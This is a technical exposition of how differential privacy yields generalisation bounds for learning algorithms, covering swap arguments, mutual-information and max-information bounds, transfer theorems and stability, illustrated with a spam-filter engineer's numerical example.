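1. Fix $S$ and $z'$. By privacy, for every threshold $t$, the probability that $\ell(h, z_i) > t$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as large when $h$ comes from $\mathcal{A}(S^{(i)})$ as when it comes from $\mathcal{A}(S)$. Integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 turns these probabilities into expected losses:
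$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(S^{(i)})}[\ell(h, z_i)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{A}(S)}[\ell(h, z_i)].$$
2. Average over $S$ and $z'$. On the left, $h$ comes from a sample that does not contain $z_i$, so $z_i$ is new data and the left-hand side becomes the expected true risk.
3. Average over $i = 1, \dots, n$. The right-hand side becomes $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the expected training error.

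The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(h)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}[L_S(h)].$$

Rearranging bounds the gap by $(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})\,\mathbb{E}[L(h)]$, which is at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ because the true risk is at most 1. For the engineer with 10,000 emails and $\varepsilon = 0.0744$, this bound is 0.072.

The last step makes the bound much looser when the classifier is good. In the multiplicative form, an average training error of 10% guarantees an average true risk of at most 10.8%, a gap of at most 0.0077. At a training error of 1%, the gap is at most 0.0008. The multiplicative form can be useful even when $\varepsilon$ is large. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the additive bound is 0.993, which is nearly vacuous, but a learner with an average training error of 0.1% still has an average true risk of at most 15%.

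### Using the whole trade-off curve

The same swap works with a finer description of privacy. Suppose someone sees the learner's output and tries to guess which of two neighbouring samples produced it. A trade-off function $f$ gives, for each false positive rate $a$, a lower limit $f(a)$ on the false negative rate. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, are mainly interested in attacks on personal data, but in an appendix they prove that

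$$\mathbb{E}[L(h)] \le 1 - f\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_S(h)]\bigr).$$

For pure privacy, with $r$ as the expected training error, the right-hand side is the smaller of $e^{\varepsilon} r$ and $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - r)$. The first expression is the bound we already have. The second comes from applying the swap argument to $1 - \ell$, the learner's success on a data point, instead of to its loss. Together they limit the gap to

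$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

which is 0.037 for the engineer, about half of 0.072.

The improvement is larger when the privacy guarantee is approximate, because a single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is a crude summary of the curve. In the logistic regression example with $\lambda = 0.118$, the theorem of Gopi and colleagues makes neighbouring outputs at least as hard to tell apart as two standard normal variables whose means differ by $s = 0.236$. The corresponding bound is

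$$\mathbb{E}[L(h)] \le \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[L_S(h)]) + s\bigr).$$

If the average training error is 10% under the 0–1 loss, then the average true risk is at most 14.8%. If we use only the pair $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the bound for the same training error weakens to 27%.

### A better constant for Gibbs samples

For a Gibbs draw, the relative entropy between neighbouring outputs is at most $\varepsilon^2/8$, because the privacy loss lies in an interval of width $\varepsilon$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between them is at most

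$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{4}.$$

Two distributions at this distance cannot give expected losses that differ by more than $\varepsilon/4$, as long as the loss lies between 0 and 1. We can put this in place of step 1 and leave steps 2 and 3 alone. When the score is the average of losses between 0 and 1, so that $\varepsilon = 2\beta/n$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(h) - L_S(h)] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{4} = \frac{\beta}{2n}.$$

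The engineer's bound is now $372/20{,}000 = 0.0186$. It is no longer a multiple of the training error, so it does not shrink as the training error falls. If the average training error is below about 24%, the plain swap argument gives a smaller bound.

It is possible to have both advantages by using the short interval directly. Suppose the privacy loss, with $S^{(i)}$ in the numerator and $S$ in the denominator, lies between $t - \varepsilon$ and $t$. Let $q$ be the expected loss on $z_i$ when $h$ comes from $\mathcal{A}(S)$, and $p$ the expected loss when it comes from $\mathcal{A}(S^{(i)})$. Then $p \le e^{t} q$ and $1 - p \ge e^{t - \varepsilon}(1 - q)$. Dividing the first inequality by the second cancels the unknown $t$:

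$$\frac{p}{1 - p} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \frac{q}{1 - q}.$$

The odds of an error on a point rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ when the point leaves the training set. As a limit on $p$, the inequality reads $p \le e^{\varepsilon} q/(1 + (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)q)$. This is a concave function of $q$, so by Jensen's inequality it survives averaging over samples:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(h)] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} r}{1 + (e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\, r}, \qquad r = \mathbb{E}[L_S(h)].$$

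The gap is largest when the training error is just under one half, where it equals $\tanh(\varepsilon/4)$, which is slightly less than $\varepsilon/4$ and never reaches 1. The table shows upper limits on the engineer's average gap for three values of the average training error.

| Bound | Training error 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any private learner, swap argument | 0.0008 | 0.0077 | 0.0386 |
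| Any private learner, trade-off function | 0.0008 | 0.0077 | 0.0358 |
| Gibbs draw, $\varepsilon/4$ | 0.0186 | 0.0186 | 0.0186 |
| Gibbs draw, odds | 0.0008 | 0.0069 | 0.0186 |

All four bounds also apply, with the appropriate $\varepsilon$, to the 0–1 error of a draw by bounded cross-entropy or local entropy.

### The mutual-information route

Information theorists start from a different quantity. The mutual information $I(S; h)$ is the relative entropy between the learner's output distribution on $S$ and its output distribution averaged over all samples, itself averaged over $S$. It measures how much the output reveals about the sample as a whole. In 2017, Xu and Raginsky, in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for any learner and any loss between 0 and 1,

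$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[L(h) - L_S(h)]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(S; h)}{2n}}.$$

The theorem extends earlier work by Russo and Zou, which covered finite sets of hypotheses. It also holds for some unbounded losses, because it requires only that $\ell(h, z)$, for each fixed $h$ and random $z$, be $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound is then $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(S;h)/n}$. A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition with $\sigma = 1/2$.

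The engineer needs an upper limit on $I(S; h)$ to compute the bound on the gap, and a loose limit makes that bound much weaker. For any two samples, the privacy loss is at most $n\varepsilon = 2\beta$, and Xu and Raginsky first use this as a limit on the mutual information. The gap is then at most $\sqrt{\beta/n}$, or 0.193 for the engineer, which is ten times the bound from Pinsker's inequality. The limit on the information is 744 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), far more than the $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats that a choice among 1,000 classifiers can carry.

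Xu and Raginsky then cite a better result. *Information-theoretic analysis of stability and bias of learning algorithms* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2016) uses Hoeffding's lemma to bound the gap of a Gibbs learner by $\beta/(2n)$. This equals $\varepsilon/4$, so the constants agree exactly.

Mutual information itself is not to blame for the factor of ten. The loss comes from comparing samples that have nothing in common. Since the data points are independent, $I(S; h)$ is at most the sum, over all $i$, of the information that $h$ gives about $z_i$ to someone who knows the other $n - 1$ points. Each term is at most the average relative entropy between neighbouring outputs, so for a Gibbs draw

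$$I(S; h) \le \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{8} = \frac{\beta^2}{2n}.$$

Putting this into Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives $\varepsilon/4$ once more.

With $\beta = 372$, the limit $\beta^2/(2n)$ is 6.92 nats, almost the same as $\ln 1{,}000$. So at this temperature the engineer could get a bound of 0.0186 without privacy, by counting classifiers. The counting bound also applies to a learner that always picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. Privacy gives the smaller additive bound when $\beta$ is lower or there are more classifiers, and it still gives a bound when there are infinitely many. At $\beta = 372$, the privacy bound still has the advantage that its odds form shrinks with the training error.

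In the extreme case where the labels are coin flips and the 1,000 classifiers make their mistakes independently, a direct calculation gives an average gap of about 0.009 for the Gibbs draw, half of the bound. The mutual information is about 1.7 nats, and Xu and Raginsky's theorem with this exact value also gives 0.009, so their inequality is nearly tight here. But the engineer can't calculate the exact mutual information without knowing $\mathcal{D}$.

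Xu and Raginsky's main theorem bounds the absolute value of the average gap. Positive and negative gaps on different samples can cancel in that average, so the paper also bounds the average of $|L(h) - L_S(h)|$. This second bound is slightly larger because it has $I(S; h) + \ln 2$ in place of $I(S; h)$. For 1,000 classifiers, the bound rises from 0.0186 to 0.0195.

### Two refinements from 2026

If a data point can take only a few values, we can bound the mutual information by counting the possible samples. When a learner ignores the order of its data, its output depends only on how often each value occurs. With two possible values, a sample of $n$ points can have $n + 1$ different counts, so $I(S; h) \le \ln(n + 1)$ for any such learner. A private learner also has similar output distributions on samples with similar counts, so we can bound the mutual information using only a few representative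 samples.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and Skoglund used this idea in 2021, comparing each sample with its nearest representative. In *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026) improve the calculation by also accounting for the overlap between the output on the sample and the outputs on the other representatives. Their sharpest version for small alphabets focuses on typical samples, in which every value occurs with a frequency close to its probability.

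At $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0744$, that version limits the average gap to 0.016 if a data point has two possible values, which is better than the 0.0186 for Gibbs draws. With three values, the bound is already 0.022. For an arbitrary private learner, the new bound is smaller than the competing bound of 0.037 for up to seven values. It helps most when $\varepsilon$ is large. At $\varepsilon = 1$ with two values, it gives 0.020, compared with 0.245 from the Gibbs argument. Most of this improvement comes from the counting, though, since $\ln(n + 1)$ alone gives 0.021. None of this helps the engineer, because an email has far too many possible values.

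The other refinement concerns probabilities of events. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, start from the fact that processing two random variables in the same way can't make their distributions easier to tell apart. Reducing each to a yes-or-no answer about an event $E$ therefore gives an inequality between $P(E)$ and $Q(E)$ for every common measure of divergence. One of these inequalities is

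$$P(E) \le \gamma\, Q(E) + E_{\gamma}(P \,\|\, Q),$$

where $E_{\gamma}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the largest value of $P(A) - \gamma Q(A)$ over all events $A$. An older inequality adds the whole probability, under $P$, that the density ratio exceeds $\gamma$. The new one adds only the excess. If we take $\gamma = e^{\varepsilon}$ and let $E$ be the event that the classifier gets $z_i$ wrong, it reproduces the swap bound for approximate privacy, $\mathbb{E}[L(h)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[L_S(h)] + \delta$.

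For the average gap this brings no improvement. Liu, Fan and Gündüz recover the mutual-information bound only up to a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|L(h) - L_S(h)| \le \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\Bigl(2\sqrt{I(S;h) + 2/e} + \sqrt{\pi}\Bigr).$$

(The published factor in front is $2\sigma/n$, but a bound with that factor would fail even for a hypothesis fixed in advance, whose average absolute gap usually shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.) With 1,000 classifiers, this bound is 0.073, nearly four times Xu and Raginsky's 0.0195. The gains are in bounds that hold with high probability for a single run.

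### When the gap and the privacy level are the same thing

All the bounds so far run from privacy to generalisation. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, looked for a form of privacy weak enough that the implication runs both ways. They kept the relative entropy between neighbouring outputs but replaced the worst case over samples with an average. A learner has on-average KL-privacy at level $\kappa$ if

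$$\mathbb{E}_{S, z'}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{A}(S) \,\|\, \mathcal{A}(S^{(1)})\bigr)\bigr] \le \kappa.$$

The theorem applies to a learner that uses the negative log-likelihood loss $\ell(h, z) = -\ln p(z \mid h)$ and samples $h$ with probability proportional to the base measure times $\exp(-\sum_i \ell(h, z_i))$. This corresponds to $\beta = n$ in the notation used here. The learner has on-average KL-privacy at level $\kappa$ if and only if its expected generalisation gap is at most $\kappa$.

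The proof is another swap. For a Gibbs draw at any $\beta$, the log-ratio of the two output densities at $h$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{n}\bigl(\ell(h, z') - \ell(h, z_1)\bigr) + \ln C_{S^{(1)}} - \ln C_S.$$

Now take the average over $S$, $z'$ and $h \sim \mathcal{A}(S)$. The two normalising constants have the same distribution, so their logarithms cancel on average. The fresh point $z'$ contributes the expected true risk and the training point $z_1$ the expected training error. What remains is an equation:

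$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathcal{A}(S) \,\|\, \mathcal{A}(S^{(1)})\bigr)\bigr] = \frac{\beta}{n}\, \mathbb{E}[L(h) - L_S(h)].$$

Privacy bounds the left-hand side by $\varepsilon^2/8 = \beta^2/(2n^2)$, so the gap is at most $\beta/(2n)$, this time without Pinsker's inequality.

The equation also explains the factor of two in the coin-flip example. The value $\varepsilon^2/8$ is for the worst case, where replacing one email changes the loss of every classifier, raising it for half of them and lowering it for the other half. With coin-flip labels, about half of the classifiers have the same loss on the old and new emails. The average relative entropy is therefore about half of $\varepsilon^2/8$, which makes the gap about half of $\beta/(2n)$.

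Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, found a similar identity for the sample as a whole. It uses mutual information together with its mirror image, the lautum information $\mathcal{L}(S; h)$ ("mutual" spelled backwards), which is the same relative entropy with its two arguments exchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(h) - L_S(h)] = \frac{I(S; h) + \mathcal{L}(S; h)}{\beta}.$$

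The identity follows from writing the sum of the two informations as a difference between two averages of the log-density $\ln P(h) - \beta L_S(h) - \ln C_S$, one with $h$ drawn given $S$ and one with $h$ independent of $S$. The first and last terms each depend on only one of the two variables, so they cancel, leaving $\beta$ times the average gap. The identity holds even if the data points are dependent, provided the true risk is defined as the expected average loss on an independent copy of the whole sample. It also shows that the average gap of a Gibbs learner is never negative.

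Lautum information is never negative either, so the gap is at least $I(S; h)/\beta$, a lower bound that Wang and colleagues had already proved. Combining it with Xu and Raginsky's upper bound removes the mutual information altogether. If $g$ is the expected gap, then $I(S; h) \le \beta g$, so $g \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 \beta g/n}$, and hence

$$g \le \frac{2\sigma^2\beta}{n}.$$

For losses between 0 and 1, this is again $\beta/(2n)$, but the argument does not require finite sensitivity. Suppose a learner estimates the centre of normally distributed data with standard deviation 1, using the absolute error $|h - z|$ as its loss. One extreme data point can change the score by any amount, so the sensitivity is infinite and the privacy lemma gives no bound. But the loss is still 1-sub-Gaussian, so with $\beta = 372$ and $n = 10{,}000$ the average gap is at most 0.074.

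### How far the equivalence reaches

Wang and colleagues state their theorem for log-likelihoods, but the proof never uses that $p(z \mid h)$ is a probability. It works for any loss for which the normalising constant and the averages are finite, and for any temperature after rescaling by $\beta/n$. For example, estimating a mean with the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ can be solved by hand. With a uniform base measure, the Gibbs distribution is normal, centred on the sample mean, with variance $1/\beta$. If the data have variance $v$, the average relative entropy between neighbouring outputs is $\beta v/n^2$. Dividing by $\beta/n$ gives an expected gap of $v/n$, which does not depend on the temperature. This draw is not $\varepsilon$-private for any finite $\varepsilon$, but its average gap is only 0.0001 when $v = 1$ and there are 10,000 data points.

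Wang and colleagues checked their result in two simulations, one releasing a mean with Laplace noise and one fitting a line through the origin. In both, the on-average KL level, suitably scaled, matched the gap they measured on fresh data. The worst-case $\varepsilon$ was orders of magnitude larger than the average privacy loss.

The equivalence fails for learners that do not sample from a Gibbs distribution. Suppose a program makes an exact Gibbs draw and then attaches a copy of the first training email to the classifier it outputs. The copy does not change the classifier's predictions or the gap, but it makes the relative entropy between neighbouring outputs infinite. For learners in general, only the implication from privacy to a small gap holds. By Pinsker's inequality, on-average KL-privacy at level $\kappa$ keeps the average gap to at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ for a loss between 0 and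 1.

That weaker result is also the relevant one when an engineer samples with one loss and reports another. If the exponent contains the bounded cross-entropy, the equation gives the gap in cross-entropy. A small gap in 0–1 error does not imply a small $\kappa$, because two classifiers can make the same mistakes with different confidence.

On-average KL-privacy is also much weaker than what most people mean by privacy. In the example of the mean, with $\beta = n = 10{,}000$ and $v = 1$, the average level is 0.0001. If a data-entry error replaces one value with another 1,000 units away, the sample mean moves by 0.1 and the relative entropy between the two output distributions is 50. Anyone who knows the other 9,999 values can tell from the output which of the two values was in the data. Such points may be too rare to affect the average much, so a Gibbs learner that generalises well can still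 expose an unusual person's record.

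## From privacy to a bound that holds for a single run

An engineer usually trains once, so a small average gap over many runs is only partly reassuring. Suppose that in 99 runs out of 100 a learner outputs a classifier chosen before any data arrive, whose average gap is zero. In the remaining run it outputs a lookup table that repeats the stored label of every training email and guesses at random on all others, which gives a training error of 0 and a true risk of 0.5. The average gap over all runs is 0.005, well below the engineer's bound of 0.0186, but one run in a hundred produces a useless classifier that makes no training errors.

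Markov's inequality turns a bound on the average into a weak bound for single runs. With 1,000 classifiers, the average absolute gap is at most 0.0195, so the inequality guarantees only that the absolute gap exceeds $0.0195/0.05 = 0.39$ in at most 5% of runs. Privacy gives a much tighter bound. With 10,000 emails and $\beta = 372$, the gap is at most 0.031 in at least 95% of runs, accounting for randomness in both the sample and the draw.

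### Max-information

Hoeffding's inequality covers a hypothesis that someone fixes before seeing the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, defined a quantity that measures how far a learner can depart from that ideal. Let $h$ be the output on the sample $S$, and let $\tilde S$ be a fresh sample, independent of $S$ and $h$. The $\alpha$-approximate max-information is the smallest $k$ such that, for every event $E$ about a sample and a hypothesis,

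$$\Pr[(S, h) \in E] \le e^{k}\, \Pr[(\tilde S, h) \in E] + \alpha.$$

(They measure $k$ in bits, with 2 in place of $e$.) Now let $E$ be the event that the gap is at least $\tau$. On the fresh sample, $h$ is independent of the data, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of $E$ to $e^{-2n\tau^2}$. On the real sample, therefore,

$$\Pr[L(h) - L_S(h) \ge \tau] \le e^{k - 2n\tau^2} + \alpha.$$

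Any other tail bound for a fixed hypothesis carries over in the same way, with the bound on the probability multiplied by $e^k$ and then increased by $\alpha$. A bound on mutual information is too weak for this. As Dwork and colleagues point out, when the mutual information is $I$, an event with probability $q$ on a fresh sample can still have probability up to $I/(2\ln(1/q))$ on the real one. With the engineer's limit of 6.92 nats, an event with $q = e^{-50}$ could happen in 7% of runs.

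For an $\varepsilon$-private learner and independent data points, the 2015 paper proved

$$k \le \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n \ln(2/\alpha)}{2}}.$$

Lampert and colleagues improved this in 2026 to

$$k \le \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{8} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n \ln(1/\alpha)}{2}}.$$

For 95% confidence, the engineer can split the 5% failure probability equally between the max-information bound and Hoeffding's inequality. Other splits hardly change the result. With $\varepsilon = 0.0744$, the 2015 bound on $k$ is 38.7 nats and the 2026 bound is 17.0. Solving $e^{k - 2n\tau^2} = 0.025$ for $\tau$ then gives a gap of at most 0.046 with the older bound and 0.032 with the newer one.

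The newer bound also simplifies. If $\alpha$ now stands for the total failure probability and each part gets half of it, the expression for $\tau^2$ is a perfect square, and the result is

$$L(h) - L_S(h) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{4} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

The first term, 0.0186, is the bound on the average gap of a Gibbs draw. The second, 0.0136, is the usual allowance for sampling error when the hypothesis is fixed. Because $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm, extreme overfitting is very unlikely. The probability of a gap above 0.05 is less than 6 in a billion.

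The proof of the 2026 bound, for pure privacy, reuses the argument that bounded the relative entropy between neighbouring outputs.

1. Write $\ln\bigl(p(h \mid S)/p(h)\bigr)$ as a sum $\Lambda_1 + \dots + \Lambda_n$, where $\Lambda_i$ is the change in the log-probability of $h$ when the value of $z_i$ becomes known, given $z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}$.
2. Fix $h$ and the first $i-1$ points. As $z_i$ varies, privacy keeps $\Lambda_i$ within an interval of width $\varepsilon$.
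3. Given $h$ and those earlier points, $z_i$ no longer follows $\mathcal{D}$. Its density relative to $\mathcal{D}$ is $e^{\Lambda_i}$, so the conditional average of $e^{-\Lambda_i}$ is 1. Hoeffding's lemma then limits the average of $\Lambda_i$ to $\varepsilon^2/8$ and the average of $e^{\lambda\Lambda_i}$ to $e^{\lambda(1+\lambda)\varepsilon^2/8}$ for every $\lambda > 0$.
4. Multiply the $n$ exponential bounds together, apply Markov's inequality to $e^{\lambda(\Lambda_1 + \dots + \Lambda_n)}$, and choose the best $\lambda$. The sum exceeds the stated $k$ with probability at most $\alpha$, which is enough to bound the max-information.

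The 2015 proof instead fixes an output and treats the log-ratio as a function of the whole sample. The log-ratio averages at most 0 over fresh samples, and replacing one point changes it by at most $\varepsilon$, so it is rarely large on a fresh sample. The proof then adjusts for $h$ depending on the real sample. The first term is four times as large because the proof does not use the fact that the ratio itself averages exactly 1 over fresh samples.

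Step 3 also bounds the average gap. It limits the mutual information of every $\varepsilon$-private learner to $n\varepsilon^2/8$, so Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives an average gap of at most $\varepsilon/4$. Comparing neighbouring outputs gave that constant only for Gibbs draws. The bound here covers every private learner because step 2 holds the output fixed and varies the data, which confines the log-ratio to an interval of width $\varepsilon$.

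According to Lampert and colleagues, $n\varepsilon^2$ is the best possible order. When the points in a sample depend on one another, the only general bound is the looser $k \le n\varepsilon$, which Dwork and colleagues proved for any distribution over data sets. Using it would raise the engineer's gap bound to 0.19, even if Hoeffding's inequality still held.

Max-information works with any tail bound. Chernoff's bound, for example, is sharper than Hoeffding's when errors are rare. With the same 17.0 nats, it limits the gap to about 0.020 when the training error is 10% and about 0.008 when it is 1%.

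The engineer can also reuse the data for a second step that is not private. Suppose the chosen filter produces a spam score, and the engineer tries ten cut-offs, all listed in advance, and keeps the one with the lowest training error. For a fixed filter, a union bound over ten cut-offs multiplies the failure probability by 10, which adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the exponent and raises the gap bound from 0.032 to 0.034. Dwork and colleagues stress this use, in which only the earlier steps have to be private and the last can be any procedure that generalises when its inputs are fixed. If several private steps follow one another, their max-informations add, as do their failure probabilities.

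### Transfer theorems

Work on adaptive data analysis gives a second way to derive a bound from privacy. Its transfer theorems quantify how accurate private answers are for the distribution, given their accuracy for the sample. When the only question is the training error of one privately chosen classifier, such a theorem bounds the difference between that error and the classifier's error on the distribution.

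The first such bound came from the earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues on statistical validity. In the pure case, an $\varepsilon$-private choice has a gap of $\tau$ or more with probability at most $3e^{-n\tau^2}$, provided that $\tau \ge \varepsilon$. The engineer's gap is therefore below 0.0744, except with probability under $10^{-23}$. Because of the condition on $\tau$, the theorem cannot give a smaller bound on the gap, even at lower confidence.

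The version for approximate privacy was much weaker. It limited the gap to $4\varepsilon$ except with probability $8\delta^{\varepsilon}$. Nissim and Stemmer (2015), in *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy*, observe that this probability exceeds 1 for settings as ordinary as $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. They proved that if $n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8}{\delta}$, the gap is at most $13\varepsilon$ except with probability

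$$\frac{2\delta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about $10^{-7}$ for the same settings.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a private learner overfits badly with some small probability $p$. If we run it on each of roughly $\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{p}$ independent samples, at least one run very likely overfits. We then use the exponential mechanism to select a run with a large gap. The whole procedure is still private, because each data point influences only one run and the final selection. But its output now overfits almost every time, which contradicts the bound on the average gap. This argument introduces large constants, and at the engineer's $\varepsilon$ the bound of $13\varepsilon$ is 0.97.

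In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) credit Bassily and colleagues (2016) with the best possible rate. For small $\varepsilon$, the probability of a gap of order $\varepsilon$ falls as $e^{-O(\varepsilon^2 n)}$. Bassily and colleagues used an amplification argument of this kind, which they call the monitor technique. Jung and colleagues call it ingenious but "a heavy hammer", because its constants stay large even after numerical optimisation.

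Their own proof does not use amplification. Suppose the learner outputs a hypothesis $h$ together with an estimate $a$ of its error, and the pair is private. Let $\bar L(h)$ be the training error of $h$ averaged over the samples that could have led to this output, each weighted by its probability given the output. The proof shows that $\bar L(h)$ is close to the true risk of $h$ and that $a$ is close to $\bar L(h)$.

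The first part follows from Bayes' rule. Given the output, the probability that the $i$-th training point was $z$ equals

$$\mathcal{D}(z) \cdot \frac{\Pr[\text{output} \mid z_i = z]}{\Pr[\text{output}]}.$$

Privacy keeps the fraction between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$, so an observer who sees the output learns little about any single training point. Given the output $h$, the expected loss on that point differs from $L(h)$ by at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. Averaging over the training points gives the same bound on the difference between $\bar L(h)$ and $L(h)$. With pure privacy, this holds for every possible output.

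The second part is a thought experiment. After the learner has announced $h$ and $a$, we discard the sample $S$ and draw a replacement $S'$ from the conditional distribution of the sample given the output. Then $S'$ and the output have the same joint distribution as $S$ and the output. So if $a$ is close to the training error on $S$ with high probability, it is also close to the training error on $S'$ with high probability. Since the learner announced $a$ before we drew $S'$, this can happen only if $a$ is usually close to the average training error on $S'$ given the output, $\bar L(h)$. By Markov's inequality, if $a$ is within $t$ of the training error except with probability $b$, it is within $t + c$ of $\bar L(h)$ except with probability $b/c$, for any $c > 0$.

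An engineer who makes a purely private draw does not need to announce an estimate. Jung and colleagues show that the training error on $S'$ concentrates around its average even though, given the output, the points of $S'$ may no longer be independent. They reveal the points one at a time and apply Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for such sequences. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the gap in either direction is at most

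$$(e^{\varepsilon} - 1) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}},$$

which is 0.104 for the engineer.

This bound can be much smaller without changing the structure of the proof. Given the output and the earlier points, the log-density of $z_i$ relative to $\mathcal{D}$ lies in an interval of width $\varepsilon$, so by Pinsker's inequality the expected loss on $z_i$ is within $\varepsilon/4$ of the true risk. That replaces $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$. The loss on each point lies in an interval of length 1, whereas the published proof allows its deviation an interval of length 2, and correcting this halves the second term. Finally, an engineer who worries only about training errors that are too low can drop the 2 inside the logarithm. The result is

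$$L(h) - L_S(h) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{4} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

or 0.031 at 95% confidence. This is the max-information bound without the need to split $\alpha$ in two, and like that bound it holds for every $\varepsilon$-private learner.

Transfer theorems also let analysts reuse a hidden test set, like Kaggle's, many times. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for this. It compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training score and reveals nothing more. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The number of models it can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit.

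### Uniform stability

A third route works with expected losses instead of output probabilities. A learner is uniformly stable with parameter $\gamma$ if replacing one training point changes its expected loss, averaged over the learner's own randomness, by at most $\gamma$ on any data point. Privacy implies stability. For a Gibbs draw with losses between 0 and 1, the earlier comparison of neighbouring outputs gave $\gamma = \varepsilon/4 = \beta/(2n)$. For approximate privacy, $\delta$ is added to $\gamma$.

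Unlike the other two routes, stability controls the gap averaged over the Gibbs draw, for the one sample that the engineer has. This average is relevant if the spam filter makes a new draw for every incoming email, but it is a poor guide if the engineer draws once and deploys the result. The learner that outputs a lookup table once in a hundred runs is stable with $\gamma = 0.01$, and its averaged gap is about 0.005 for a typical sample. A stability bound therefore does not rule out occasional draws with a very large gap.

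The classical stability bound comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent data points can rise above its mean if no single point affects it much. Replacing one point changes the averaged true risk by at most $\gamma$ and the averaged training error by at most $\gamma + 1/n$. Since the mean of the averaged gap is at most $\gamma$, the averaged gap is at most

$$\gamma + (2n\gamma + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

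with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For a Gibbs draw, $2n\gamma = \beta$, so the engineer has to multiply the usual sampling error of 0.0122 by 373. The result is 4.6, which is meaningless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Even at $\beta = 10$ the bound is 0.135.

Newer results on stable algorithms avoid this multiplication but add logarithmic factors. *Generalization Bounds and Algorithms for Learning to Communicate over Additive Noise Channels* (Weinberger, 2021) applied them to a Gibbs algorithm that gradually removes bad codewords from a code for noisy communication. The resulting bound describes how the gap shrinks as the number of noise samples grows, but only up to constants and logarithms, so it gives no numerical value for a particular sample size.

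With pure privacy, the engineer can instead derive an averaged bound from the single-draw one. Setting $\alpha = 0.00005$ in the single-draw bound limits the gap to 0.041. By Markov's inequality, for at least 95% of samples the chance of a draw with a larger gap is at most 0.001. The averaged gap on those samples is then at most $0.041 + 0.001 = 0.042$.

### What changes when $\delta$ is positive

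The learner with the lookup table is $(0, 0.01)$-differentially private, because its output depends on the sample in only 1% of runs. A positive $\delta$ therefore permits catastrophic overfitting in rare runs, and milder overfitting can occur more often. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and a learner memorises a random tenth of the sample with probability $10\delta$ and ignores the data otherwise. Each training point affects the output with probability $\delta$, so the learner is $(0, \delta)$-private. When it memorises, its training error is about 0.45 and its true risk is 0.5. In general, a learner can memorise a random fraction $\tau$ of the sample with probability $\delta/\tau$, which produces a gap of about $\tau/2$. This matches the $\delta/\varepsilon$ in the theorem of Nissim and Stemmer, who state that their failure probability is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

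Max-information is more fragile. Lampert and colleagues prove that no finite bound in terms of $n$, $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\alpha$ exists when $\alpha < n\delta$. Their counterexample is a program that prints nothing with probability $1 - n\delta$ and otherwise prints one randomly chosen training point with its position. Replacing a data point matters only if the program prints that very point, so the program is $(0, \delta)$-private. Now consider the event that the printed point matches the sample. It has probability $n\delta$ on the real sample. On a fresh sample it has probability $n\delta/M$ if a data point has $M$ equally likely values. With $\alpha$ below $n\delta$, the max-information is at least

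$$\ln M + \ln\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{n\delta}\right),$$

which grows without limit as $M$ increases. Printing one training point is a serious breach of privacy but is hardly overfitting. For this reason a transfer theorem, which concerns only the gap, can still apply when max-information is infinite.

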